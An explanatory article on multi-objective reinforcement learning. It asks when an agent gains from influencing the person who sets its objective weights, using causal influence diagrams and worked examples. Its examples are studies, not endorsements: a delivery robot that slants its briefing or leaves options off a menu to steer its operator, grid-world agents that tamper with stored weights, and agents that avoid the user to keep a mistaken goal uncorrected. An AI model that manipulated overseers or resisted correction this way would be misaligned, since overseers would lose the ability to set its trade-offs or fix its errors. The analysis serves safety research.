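# When an agent gains from influencing the person who sets its objective weights

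## Agents whose trade-offs are chosen by a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over an episode, which is one bounded run of the task. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several rewards, one for each thing the designers care about, so someone has to decide how much each objective counts. In many designs, a person decides this only after training has finished. By then the agent may be acting in front of that person and may be able to influence the decision.

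### One reward per objective

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Its operators want electricity, enough irrigation water for the farms downstream and a low risk of flooding, and these aims conflict: water stored for the summer raises the lake and with it the flood risk. An agent running the dam gates would receive a reward vector r at every step, with one entry per objective. The value of a policy π is then a vector as well, the expected sum of the rewards it collects:

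V^π = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

With a single reward, any two policies have an order. Vectors often have none, because one policy may produce more power while another floods less. The usual remedy is a set of objective weights w, positive numbers that sum to one, and a total score for each policy equal to the weighted sum w·V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

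Suppose three reservoir policies have returns, on power and on flood safety, of (10, 2), (3, 8) and (6, 4). With weights of 0.8 on power and 0.2 on flood safety, they score 8.4, 4.0 and 5.6, so the first is best. With the weights swapped, they score 3.6, 7.0 and 4.4, so the second is best. These two policies tie when the weight on power is 6/13, or about 0.46. The third policy is not best at any weighting, even though neither of the others is better on both objectives.

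At 0.46, a tiny change in the weights switches the agent from a power-seeking policy to a cautious one. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) list such jumps as a weakness of weighted sums, along with a tendency to produce extreme solutions. They replace the sum with a smooth nonlinear formula and prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, each weighting then has exactly one best return vector, which changes continuously with the weights as long as none gets too close to zero. Most of the work discussed below uses the plain weighted sum, so a slight change in what a person asks for can sometimes change the agent's behaviour a great deal.

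### Leaving the weights until after training

One way to postpone the choice is to train a coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best one for every weighting a person might choose. In the reservoir example, the first two policies are enough. Hayes and colleagues note that a finite set always suffices for weighted sums when the number of states and actions is finite, and that random mixtures of its members cover nonlinear preferences too. A coin toss between the first two policies gives (6.5, 5) on average, which beats the third policy on both objectives. They also warn that randomness is sometimes unacceptable. People living below the dam would not accept a small chance that the gates open and drain the lake, however good the average result.

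Storing a separate policy for every trade-off becomes unwieldy as problems grow. A weight-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input and changing its behaviour with them. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) describes one way to train such a policy, called the envelope method. A neural network receives the current state and a weight vector w, and for each available action it outputs a vector Q of estimated future returns, one per objective. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws w at random. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest w·Q, occasionally takes a random action to explore, and stores what happened.

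To learn, the algorithm pairs a batch of stored steps with a fresh batch of random weight vectors and moves each estimate towards the target

y = r + γQ(s′, a*, w*)

where s′ is the next state, and a* and w* are the action and the sampled weight vector whose estimate scores highest under the current w. Older methods searched over actions only. The envelope method also searches over what the network has learned under other weights, and borrows it whenever it would serve the current weights better. Yang and colleagues prove that the exact version of this update converges to values as good as the best attainable ones for every weighting.

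One test of the envelope agent used a dialogue system for booking restaurants, which had to trade off completing the booking against keeping the conversation short. Over 5,000 test dialogues with random user weights, the envelope agent averaged a weighted score of 2.65, against 2.38 for the older method. Its success rate rose as users put more weight on success, while the success rate of agents with a single fixed objective stayed the same. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.* with five objectives, the envelope agent averaged 321 and the older method 163, though results varied widely between runs.

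A person can give the trained network a weight vector directly. Yang and colleagues also tried to infer hidden weights from total scores alone, by searching for the weights that made the trained policy score highest. In a task about finding fruit with particular nutrients, the search put roughly three quarters or more of the weight on the right nutrient after 15 episodes. It worked less well in the *Mario* game, where the largest inferred weight was on the wrong objective in two of the five variants after 100 episodes.

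For the question of influence, the important detail is where w comes from during training. A random draw supplies it, nothing the agent does can affect the draw, and the value holds until the episode ends. Recent work has kept to much the same pattern: *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) pairs one weight vector with each training episode, and Kubo and colleagues train their network on weights from a uniform distribution. Agents trained like this have never met a person whose weights respond to them. (Whether they reliably obey the weights they receive is a separate matter, which some of the simulations below test.)

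### When the person chooses

Hayes and colleagues describe six scenarios that differ in when and how the weights are set outside training. In the known utility function scenario, the user's preferences are available from the start, so a single policy is enough. In the unknown utility function scenario, they become available later. For example, a wind farm operator who cannot yet say how much turbine wear to accept for an extra unit of power can train a coverage set now and apply the trade-off once it becomes clear. Decision support is similar, except that a person, or a council acting for everyone who lives around a lake, chooses from the available policies without writing the preference down as a formula. The dynamic utility function scenario covers preferences that change while the system is in use, as when a new government wants different military equipment from its predecessor.

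The remaining two involve the person's judgement more directly. In interactive decision support, the agent queries the user while it is still learning, for instance by offering possible journeys to rank. In review and adjust, the user picks a policy, reviews it before it runs, and picks another if their preferences have changed. The review can also change the list of objectives. In a hypothetical example from Hayes and colleagues, a traffic controller's pollution maps show high levels around a school, so the city adds a separate objective for sensitive areas.

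In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to the argument by Silver and others that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) propose this last scenario as a standing procedure for advanced AI. In their review-and-adjust cycle, the system computes a set of optimal policies for all the trade-offs it might face, selects one and executes it. An overseer then reviews the outcome, either routinely or because something went wrong. If the outcome was undesirable but the system's predictions were sound, the overseer selects a different trade-off, with no retraining. If the predictions were bad, the system needs more training, and if an objective was missing, the model of the problem has to be rebuilt. The overseer may be a human, the AI itself or another AI.

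Both papers treat a change of mind as something to accommodate. Hayes and colleagues state that the decision problem stays the same in such cases and that only "the external preferences have changed". That seems right for a change of government, since the procurement software did not affect the election result. Calling the preferences external is a much bigger assumption when someone revises the weights after watching the agent work.

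### The case for run-time choice

Still, there is a good argument for letting people set and revise trade-offs at run time. Otherwise, engineers write one reward formula, train the agent, look at what it does and adjust the penalties until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a semi-blind process. The engineers try only a few of the possible trade-offs, and the weights are a poor guide to outcomes because doubling the reward for power need not double the power. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a mechanical clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results, while the second compared several trade-offs and found some that were better. The process also leaves engineers with decisions that other people should make. For example, a government, rather than its software contractors, should decide how much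 flood risk to accept for the sake of irrigation.

Vamplew and colleagues add an ethical argument. Philosophers disagree about what is right, and moral values differ between cultures and political parties, so nobody should expect the people who specify an AI's rewards to get them right, "especially not in one go". Priorities also change over a long deployment. If people can change a system's trade-offs at run time, they can correct a mistake at once. Separate objectives also make the mistake easier to find. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. With a single score, the owner learns that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451 points, whereas with several, the owner learns that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then object to that estimate or to the importance the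 robot gave the risk.

Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system "may be motivated to, and highly capable of, deceiving human overseers", or that its reasoning may be too complex for people to follow. They reply that attempting oversight is better than not attempting it and that several objectives give more transparency than one, but they admit that none of this guarantees a manageable system. This is a reasonable comparison between designs, but it explains little about where the motive to deceive would come from. Yang and colleagues observe that once the weights are fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary single-reward problem, so the agent has whatever incentives that reward creates. Having several objectives therefore helps against deception only if one of them penalizes it. The motive can also arise before superintelligence, because an agent can stand to gain from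 misleading someone long before it is able to.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Researchers study such motives with causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what in an agent's situation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines one as a graph of nodes and arrows, without loops, with three types of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, stand for what the agent maximises, and no arrows leave them. All other nodes are chance nodes, usually circles, which the paper calls structure nodes.

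An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the first variable can causally affect the second. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which many authors draw dotted, and shows what the agent knows when it decides. A directed path is any route that follows the arrows forwards.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. The user's original opinions feed a model of those opinions, and an information link runs from the model to the decision. One directed path goes straight from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. Another goes from posts to the user's influenced opinions and then to clicks, so the system might also get clicks by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an instrumental control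 incentive on something only if it lies on a directed path from decision to utility. Such an incentive is roughly a reason to use something as a means to reward, and the next section defines it exactly. The system has no such incentive on the user's original opinions, even if controlling them would increase clicks, because they are settled before it acts and so lie on no such path.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains that an arrow in a diagram means only that one thing *can* depend on another, and in a particular case it may not. The absence of a path can therefore rule out an incentive, but a diagram can't establish that an incentive exists or how strong it is. The diagram is also reliable only if the person who drew it put the arrows in the right places.

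### Shaping the choice and altering the weights

The person's run-time choice enters such a diagram as a chance node. If the agent's score uses the chosen weights, an arrow runs from the choice to the utility. If the person sets the weights before the agent acts, an information link runs from the choice to the agent's decision, and no arrow runs back. If the person watches the agent and then adjusts the weights, the agent's actions affect what the person sees and therefore what the person chooses. The question is then whether the agent gains by influencing that choice.

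The reservoir figures show why it might. The best available policy scores close to 10 when nearly all the weight is on power and close to 8 when nearly all of it is on flood safety, but only about 5.7 at the tie between them. An agent scored by whatever weights its operator ends up with would therefore score higher if the operator cared almost entirely about one objective than if the operator balanced the two.

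Influencing the person who sets the weights is different from a cruder possibility, in which the agent changes the stored weights itself. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the cruder case with a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is a weighted sum of the two counts, and each weight is stored on a tile of the grid. Standing on one of these tiles flips its weight between −1 and +1, while visiting the user's tile restores the intended values of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both weights to +1 and collects everything, and the user's opinion about rocks plays no part in this.

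Researchers call such direct interference with the reward mechanism wireheading. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes it from feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the users who train its reward model. Influencing a person's choice of weights at run time is closer to feedback tampering. The two problems also need different defences. Locking the file that holds the weights would stop an agent from rewriting them, but it would not stop an operator who has come to share the agent's preferred trade-off from sincerely entering it.

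It is harder to say whether that operator has been wronged. Everitt and colleagues count influence on a reward function as tampering only when it breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the function to match their intentions. An accurate flood forecast that leads a minister to put more weight on safety doesn't break those conditions, and the review-and-adjust cycle depends on people changing their minds for reasons like that. Designers who want the benefits of the cycle therefore have to let the agent's conduct influence the person's choice, and look instead at how that choice affects the agent's reward.

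## Causal analysis: weights fixed before an episode and weights chosen during it

An agent gains from influencing the person's choice of weights only if its conduct affects the choice and the choice affects its reward. The definition of an instrumental control incentive formalizes this condition and comes with a test that uses only the diagram.

### The instrumental control incentive

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give every chance and utility node in a causal influence diagram a function that computes the node's value from the nodes that point to it and a random term of its own. The decision node gets its function when the agent adopts a policy. The random terms then determine the value of every node, so one can rerun the same situation by keeping those terms fixed and changing a single thing.

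The definition relies on a nested counterfactual, a what-if with another what-if inside it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the theory, explains this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects students' test results both directly and by changing how many students attend. To isolate the effect of attendance, we can imagine that the lecture stays offline but that as many students attend as would have if it had gone online. The test result in this mixed case is the nested counterfactual.

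In general, let X be the variable of interest and d a decision that the agent could have made instead of its actual one. First work out X(d), the value that X would have taken under d. Then let the agent act as it actually does, force X to the value X(d), and compute the utility that results, written U_{X(d)}. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X, in a context c that it observes before deciding, if every optimal policy π* gives

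E_π*[U_{X(d)} | c] ≠ E_π*[U | c]

for some alternative decision d. Everitt and colleagues leave the role of d implicit, while Carey and colleagues spell it out and also require that c has a positive probability of occurring.

Side effects do not count, even if an optimal agent changes X in the same way every time it acts. If X has no bearing on the agent's reward, replacing X with X(d) does not change that reward, so the two sides are equal.

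### The path criterion

As stated earlier, an agent can have this incentive on X only if X lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility. Everitt and colleagues also prove the converse for diagrams with one decision, which is that if such a path exists, some set of functions produces the incentive.

The definition shows why the path is necessary. If no path leads from the decision to X, X(d) equals X. If no path leads from X to a utility node, forcing X to another value does not change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, whatever functions the nodes have.

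The converse is less informative about any particular system. To prove it, Carey and colleagues make each variable on the path copy the one before it and set all other variables to zero. The best decision is then 1, which earns a utility of 1, but the utility would be 0 if X took the value it would have had under a decision of 0. This proves that no test based on the diagram alone can be sharper. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, because a real system with the same diagram may behave nothing like a chain of copies.

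The theorem covers a single decision, but an agent whose weights change partway through a run acts both before and after the change. Everitt and colleagues note that one can treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, or fix the policy for later actions and treat those actions as chance nodes. Their own examples concern exam grades and clicks. The rest of this section derives its claims about objective weights from their theorem.

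### Weights the agent cannot affect

In the simplest setup, designers fix the weights before training, which makes them constants in the reward formula. The causal diagram has an arrow from the weights to the utility node but no path from the agent's decision to the weights, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them.

The answer is the same when the weights are drawn afresh for each episode, as in the envelope method. The diagram now has an information link from the weights to the decision, but still has no path from the decision back to the weights. Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues use a similar setup in *Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their tasks come in a series and differ only in their reward weights, and they cache learned policies to speed up learning on each new task.

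The information link does create a different, desirable incentive, called a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would change its decision, in at least some circumstances, when something outside the model changed that variable. Weights normally have this property when the objectives conflict, which is why changing the weights changes the agent's behaviour. Designers want the weights to influence the agent without giving the agent anything to gain by influencing the weights.

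Nothing changes if a person, instead of a random number generator, sets the weights before the episode starts. The person's choice may depend on their mood, their politics or last week's news, but it cannot depend on actions the agent has yet to take. (Actions in earlier episodes could affect it, which is a problem for the simulations discussed later.)

Such an agent can still score higher under some weights than others. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used a broader concept, the intervention incentive, which is present whenever an agent would score higher if it could set a variable at will. Carey and colleagues object that a chess program would always have such an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. That objection is good if the aim is to predict what the program will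 do, but the broader concept still helps designers see what an agent would gain if someone later added an arrow to the diagram. For example, a software update that lets users revise the weights during a run could create an instrumental control incentive without any change to the agent or its reward formula.

Carey and colleagues also caution that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if a second variable acts as a proxy for it. An agent may have reasons unrelated to the weights for changing a person's opinions, as some formal models discussed later allow, and that change might shift the person's next choice of weights.

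### Weights that change on a schedule

Weights can also change while the agent is working without the agent being able to influence them. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose objectives vary in importance over time. Their method stores a few policies, chooses a suitable one for the current weights, and keeps improving it. They tested it on network routing and a version of the Buridan's ass problem, named after the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equal piles of hay.

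*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to problems too large for stored tables, using a single weight-conditioned network that learns from images. In its main test problem, Minecart, a cart digs two kinds of ore from five mines, sells the ore at its base and burns fuel on the way. The weights represent prices, and the possible prices fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. If fuel is expensive enough, the best policy is to collect nothing.

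A network trained only on the current weights tends to forget how to act under earlier ones. To prevent this, Abels and colleagues train it on each stored step twice, once with the current weights and once with weights picked at random from earlier ones. They also add a second memory that keeps a varied selection of past episodes, so that new experience doesn't displace experience that is useful for other weights.

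The experiments tested the methods under two schedules, with ten runs each. In the abrupt schedule for Minecart, the weights changed to a new random setting every 50,000 steps. In the gradual schedule, they moved steadily to a random target over ten episodes, then began moving to another. The experiments measured regret, the gap between the best attainable score under the current weights and the score the agent got. With abrupt changes, the new network with its second memory had an average regret of 0.18 per episode, against 0.32 for an ordinary network trained only on the current weights. With gradual changes, the figures were 0.22 and 0.40. A method that trained a separate network for each weighting performed well under abrupt changes but had a regret above 0.7 under gradual ones, because none of its networks had time to learn.

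These are tests of adaptation. At every step, the algorithm fetches the current weights from a function whose only input is the time step, so the agent's actions and rewards cannot affect them. Both schedules stretch over many episodes, but the same function could change the weights during an episode without creating a causal path from the agent's decision to the weights. A change during an episode is therefore harmless in itself. The agent may gain from predicting the schedule. For example, if it could predict tomorrow's ore price, it could time the cart's trips accordingly, but it could not change the price.

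In practice it can be hard to tell whether weights follow a schedule of this kind. Vaishnav, Donta and Magnusson (2025) study routing in networks of small connected devices, where priorities shift in real time and saving energy makes the network last longer. Suppose an operator raises the weight on energy whenever the batteries run low. The weights then depend on the condition of the network, which the agent affects because its routing drains the batteries. A causal path runs from the agent's decision through the battery level to the weights and on to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to influence the weights even though it never communicates with the operator.

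One way to expose a causal path from the agent's actions to its weights is to write down the rule that updates the weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* models how preferences change by adding them to the state of the environment. In a model like this, the agent cannot influence the next weights if they depend only on the present weights and on chance. If they also depend on the agent's action, or on anything else the action affects, a path exists.

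### A person who reacts to the agent

Suppose a person watches the agent and sets the weights partway through the episode. Under realised-weight scoring, the agent's reward uses the weights that person chooses. This completes the path from the agent's decision, through the weights, to its reward, so an instrumental control incentive is possible. Whether one exists depends on the numerical values.

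Imagine a delivery robot that briefs its operator before it sets out. Its best fast run earns 10 for speed and 0 for care, while its best careful run earns 0 for speed and 6 for care. After the briefing, the operator puts all the weight on one objective and the robot carries out the best run for it. The operator chooses speed with probability 0.3 after a neutral briefing, 0.8 after one slanted towards speed and 0.1 after one slanted towards care. Any slant costs 1 point on both objectives, so it lowers the total by 1 whatever the operator decides. The expected scores are:

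neutral: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2

slanted to speed: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 8.2

slanted to care: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 5.4

The robot does best by slanting the briefing towards speed. The table compares this result with some variations.

| Situation | Neutral | Slanted to speed | Slanted to care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised weights, as described | 7.2 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Weights fixed on speed beforehand | 10 | 9 | 9 |
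| Weights fixed on care beforehand | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Realised weights, any slant costs 3 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Realised weights, careful run earns 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Realised weights, careful run earns 18 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 16.2 |

If the weights are fixed before the episode, the robot only loses a point by slanting the briefing. This is true whatever the fixed weights are, because the briefing can no longer change which run the robot carries out or how that run is scored.

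The nested counterfactual isolates the robot's gain from influencing the operator's choice. It keeps the slant towards speed, including its penalty, but has the operator choose as they would have after a neutral briefing. The expected score then falls from 8.2 to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 6.2, so the robot gains 2 points through the operator's choice and loses 1 to the penalty. In general, slanting the briefing raises the expected score when the increase in the probability of the higher-scoring choice, multiplied by the difference between the two scores, exceeds the penalty. Here the product is 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the penalty is 1.

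If slanting the briefing loses the robot 3 points, it does best with a neutral briefing, but the formal incentive remains. A neutral robot scores 7.2, and it would score 9.2 if its operator made the choices that a slant towards speed would have produced. The definition requires only that these scores differ. An agent can thus have an instrumental control incentive on someone's choice and still have good reason to brief them neutrally. Anyone who finds the incentive in a real system would need to know how much the agent loses by exerting influence before predicting that it will manipulate people.

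When the careful run also earns 10, the robot scores 10 whichever objective the operator picks. It gains nothing by changing the choice, so the incentive disappears even though the causal path is still there.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a related test for whether an agent intends an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would have been just as happy with another action that was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but he wouldn't if the insurer were going to pay regardless. He therefore intended to get the payout but not to destroy the car.

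By this test, the robot slants its briefing in order to change the operator's choice. If a neutral briefing were guaranteed to produce the same choices, it would score 9.2 and the robot would have no reason to slant. If the weights were fixed beforehand, a briefing might still change the operator's opinions, but only as a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. Ward and colleagues prove that intention and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical criterion, so a missing path rules out both.

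None of these scores depends on which briefing is accurate. Suppose the route passes a school and the briefing that leans towards care is the truthful one. The robot would still expect 5.4 from giving it and 8.2 from leaning the other way. Realised-weight scoring rewards the robot according to the weights the operator chooses, whether or not the operator was well informed.

The robot could discover this without understanding persuasion. If it tried the briefings at random and recorded its scores, a few dozen trials of each would usually be enough to show that the slant towards speed scores higher than neutrality. But it would need to be learning while operators responded to it. A policy trained on random weights has never been rewarded for a slant, and if it stops learning before it meets an operator, no later reward can teach it to slant. The incentive matters for agents that keep learning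 in use, and for agents that plan ahead with a model of the operator, unless they judge the future by their current weights, as the agents in the next section do.

The timing of the scoring also matters, because in some systems the final weights might apply to rewards that the agent has already collected. If the robot had earned 5 points for speed before the briefing, a choice of speed would be worth 15 points in total and a choice of care would still be worth 6. By influencing the operator's choice, the slant would then gain the robot 4.5 points instead of 2, because the robot would also benefit from getting the operator to value work it had already done.

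### Which weights the agent would prefer

Most people would divide the weight between speed and care. If the score is a weighted sum, we can derive from it which divisions suit the agent best.

Let f(w) be the best score attainable at weights w, which is the largest value of w·V over all policies. The score of any one policy is a straight line when plotted against the weights. The best attainable score always follows the highest of these lines, so its graph bends upwards, or in mathematical terms is convex. For any two weightings w and v, and any number λ between 0 and 1,

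f(λw + (1−λ)v) ≤ λf(w) + (1−λ)f(v)

This holds because the best policy for the mixture scores no higher at w than the best policy for w, and no higher at v than the best policy for v. Every weighting is a mixture of the extreme weightings, which each put all the weight on one objective. The best score at any weighting is therefore at most a weighted average of the best scores at the extremes, which is at most the largest of them.

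For the delivery robot, with weight w on speed and the rest on care,

f(w) = max(10w, 6(1−w))

The score is 6 when all the weight is on care. It falls to its lowest point, 3.75, when the weight on speed is 0.375, and then climbs to 10 when all the weight is on speed. As with the reservoir, the lowest point comes where the two best policies tie.

The robot can gain from a change in the weights without changing its behaviour. If a run scores V₁ on speed and V₂ on care, moving a small amount of weight ε from care to speed changes its weighted score by ε(V₁ − V₂). The robot therefore gains whenever weight moves towards the objective on which its run scores higher.

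The direction in which an agent would push therefore depends on how much influence it has. Suppose an operator puts a weight of 0.3 on speed, which gives the robot 4.2 points. Lowering the weight to 0.2 raises the score to 4.8, while raising it to 0.4 reduces the score to 4.0. If the robot can shift the weight by only 0.1, it does best by strengthening the operator's existing preference for care. Raising the weight beats lowering it to 0.2 only if the weight passes 0.48. A robot with enough influence to do that would rather shift the operator towards speed, and would ideally raise the weight to 1.

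Convexity also means the robot gains from operators who choose extreme weights. It earns 8 points on average with an operator who tosses a coin to decide whether to put all the weight on speed or all of it on care, but only 5 with one who always weights the two equally, although both operators put the same average weight on each objective.

Which extreme the robot prefers depends on how the designers scaled the rewards. If they had awarded the careful run 18 points instead of 6, with all else unchanged, the robot would have preferred the slant towards care, which would have been worth 16.2 points against 15.6 for neutrality. That preference would not mean the robot had come to value safety. Awarding 10 points to both runs would remove its preference for one extreme over the other, but an evenly balanced operator would still be worth 5 points to it and a single-minded one 10.

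Nonlinear scoring can give a different result. Suppose the only available policy earns 5 on each objective, and the score is √(w₁V₁) + √(w₂V₂). The score is about 3.16 at equal weights and about 2.24 when all the weight is on one objective, so the agent would gain by making the operator's weights more balanced. The smooth formula that Kubo and colleagues use in place of a weighted sum would need its own analysis.

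### Choosing from a menu

In decision support and in the review-and-adjust cycle, the person picks a policy from a list and may never enter any weights. The order and wording of the list can affect which policy they pick. The agent has an incentive to exploit this only if something rewards it for presenting the list.

Suppose the algorithm trains a separate policy for each weighting, a simple program lists all the policies with the returns they achieved in tests, and a person picks one before the run. The policy's actions during the run cannot change that choice because they come after it. No policy was rewarded during training for being picked, so training did nothing to make the policies look attractive to the person choosing. The situation is similar if the list shows a network's estimates of future returns instead of test results, provided that training only moves those estimates towards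 the returns that follow. An estimate may still be wrong and mislead someone, but the system gains nothing from the error.

If the agent assembles the menu and is then scored on the chosen policy under the weights that policy was trained for, a causal path now runs from the agent's decision through the menu and the operator's pick to the reward. Suppose the delivery robot offers both its fast and careful runs, and the operator would choose speed three times in ten. The expected score is 7.2. If the robot leaves out the careful run, the operator has to accept the fast one and the score is 10, which is better than with any of the briefings. The robot doesn't have to say anything false to get this score, and the operator may care about safety as much as before.

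The robot's preference would reverse if the operator stated the weights separately, before seeing the menu, and the reward used those weights. With probability 0.7, the operator has put all the weight on care, and the fast run scores zero. A menu with only the fast run therefore has an expected score of 3, while the full menu still has 7.2, so the robot does better by offering both runs. This protection fails if the robot can brief the operator before the operator states the weights, because it could slant the briefing as before.

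A menu can also create an incentive without any weights in the reward. For example, a company might train the component that writes the menu on how often people accept one of its suggestions. That component would gain by influencing people's picks, even if every policy on the list had been trained with fixed weights. Operators could not detect this from the menu, since a simple program that prints test results might produce the same list. They would have to find out whether the component was ever rewarded for what people picked.

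## Causal analysis: agents that plan with their current weights

The delivery robot slants its briefing because the weights its operator picks also determine its score. An obvious remedy is to have the robot judge the future by the weights it holds now, so that the operator's later choice can't make its results count for more. Everitt and colleagues examine this remedy in their paper on reward tampering. They discuss reward functions in general, whose parameters determine how a state of the world is turned into a reward. Objective weights are one kind of parameter. To apply their results to weights, let the reward at step t be w_t·r(S_t), where S_t is the state, r(S_t) lists how well that state does on each objective, and w_t are the weights in force at step t.

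### Why a standard agent may want different weights

A standard agent uses realised-weight scoring, meaning it maximises the sum of w_t·r(S_t) over the episode. In Claim 1, Everitt and colleagues state that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, because tampering can earn it more reward without making the world better for its user. One exception is an agent whose weights already give every state the highest possible reward.

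In their grid world of rocks and diamonds, the weights initially reward rocks instead of diamonds, by mistake. An ordinary agent sets both weights to +1. The agent's direct path out of its starting corner crosses the user's tile, which corrects the weights. The designers don't want the agent to walk around the user or step on the tiles that store the weights.

### Scoring the future by today's weights

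Everitt and colleagues trace the remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described agents that can rewrite any part of their own program, including the reward function. He proposed that such an agent simulate where its plans would lead and evaluate the results with the reward function it has at that moment. Applied to weights, this is current-weight scoring. At step k the agent maximises

w_k·r(S_{k+1}) + w_k·r(S_{k+2}) + …

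instead of

w_{k+1}·r(S_{k+1}) + w_{k+2}·r(S_{k+2}) + …

The agent might still prefer a different w_k, but those weights were set before it acted, and later weights no longer appear in the sum.

An agent's later weights still determine its later behaviour. If its weights switch from favouring rocks to favouring diamonds halfway through an episode, it may spend the first half pushing rocks into the goal area and the second half clearing them out. Such behaviour is called time-inconsistent (TI). Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can deal with this inconsistency, and which one it uses determines whether it still has a reason to influence the person.

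### Agents that expect their weights to change

A TI-considering agent accounts for future changes to its own weights. It plans backwards from the last step, where it works out what it would do in every possible state under every possible weighting. It then uses those answers to plan the step before, and so on back to the present. It can therefore foresee that, if its weights change, it will later do things that score badly by its current weights.

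A TI-considering agent has a new reason to care about its weights. Everitt and colleagues draw the diagram as if a different agent acted at each step, each with its own weights. A path then runs from the first agent's action to the second agent's weights, to the second agent's action and the resulting state, and then to the first agent's score. Their Claim 2 is that, under three assumptions discussed below, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The argument formalises the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents will want to keep their goals because those goals are then more likely to be achieved.

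Preserving the weights here means ensuring that whatever is best under the later weights is also best under the present ones. The weights in a weighted sum can change somewhat without changing which option is best. The delivery robot's careful run is best whenever the weight on speed is below 0.375, so a robot with all its weight on care has no reason to resist an operator who wants to raise the weight on speed to 0.3, but it does have a reason to resist an increase to 0.5.

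In the grid world, an optimal TI-considering agent leaves the weight tiles alone, walks around the user and gathers rocks. It has no incentive to give itself easier weights, but by avoiding the user it preserves a mistake that the user would have corrected.

The briefing example gives the same pattern in numbers. Suppose that the robot's current weight is all on care and everything else is as before. By the robot's present standard, the fast run is then worth nothing:

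neutral: 0.7 × 6 = 4.2

slanted to care: 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4

slanted to speed: 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2

The robot slants the briefing towards care to keep the operator from changing its weights. The margin is slim, and the robot would stay neutral if slanting took more than 1.2 points off its score. If all its current weight were on speed, it would have much more to protect. A slant towards speed would then score 7 against 3 for neutrality, and the robot would slant as long as doing so took less than 5 points off its score. If its current weights were exactly at the tie between the two runs, the robot would be indifferent to the operator's choice.

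### Agents that plan as if nothing will change

A TI-ignoring agent chooses each action as if it would control all later actions with its current weights. Everitt and colleagues take the idea from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can interrupt. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their criterion that an agent is safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it learns a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions never happened again. Similarly, a TI-ignoring agent plans as if its weights will not change. It doesn't need to plan backward or predict its future weights.

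According to Claim 3, an agent that plans with its current weights has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. This claim requires only two of the three assumptions. In the agent's plan, later weights affect neither its later actions nor its score, so no causal path from its actions to its score runs through those weights.

An optimal TI-ignoring agent in the grid world sets out to gather rocks. It takes the direct route across the user's tile, receives the correct weights and then gathers diamonds as intended. This outcome depends on the layout. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. These results are also deductions about optimal agents. Everitt and colleagues leave practical algorithms based on the designs, and tests of them, to later work.

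The table sets the TI-ignoring robot beside the others.

| How the robot plans | Current weight | Neutral | Slanted to speed | Slanted to care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised weights | any | 7.2 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| TI-considering | care | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| TI-considering | speed | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| TI-ignoring | care | 6 | 5 | 5 |
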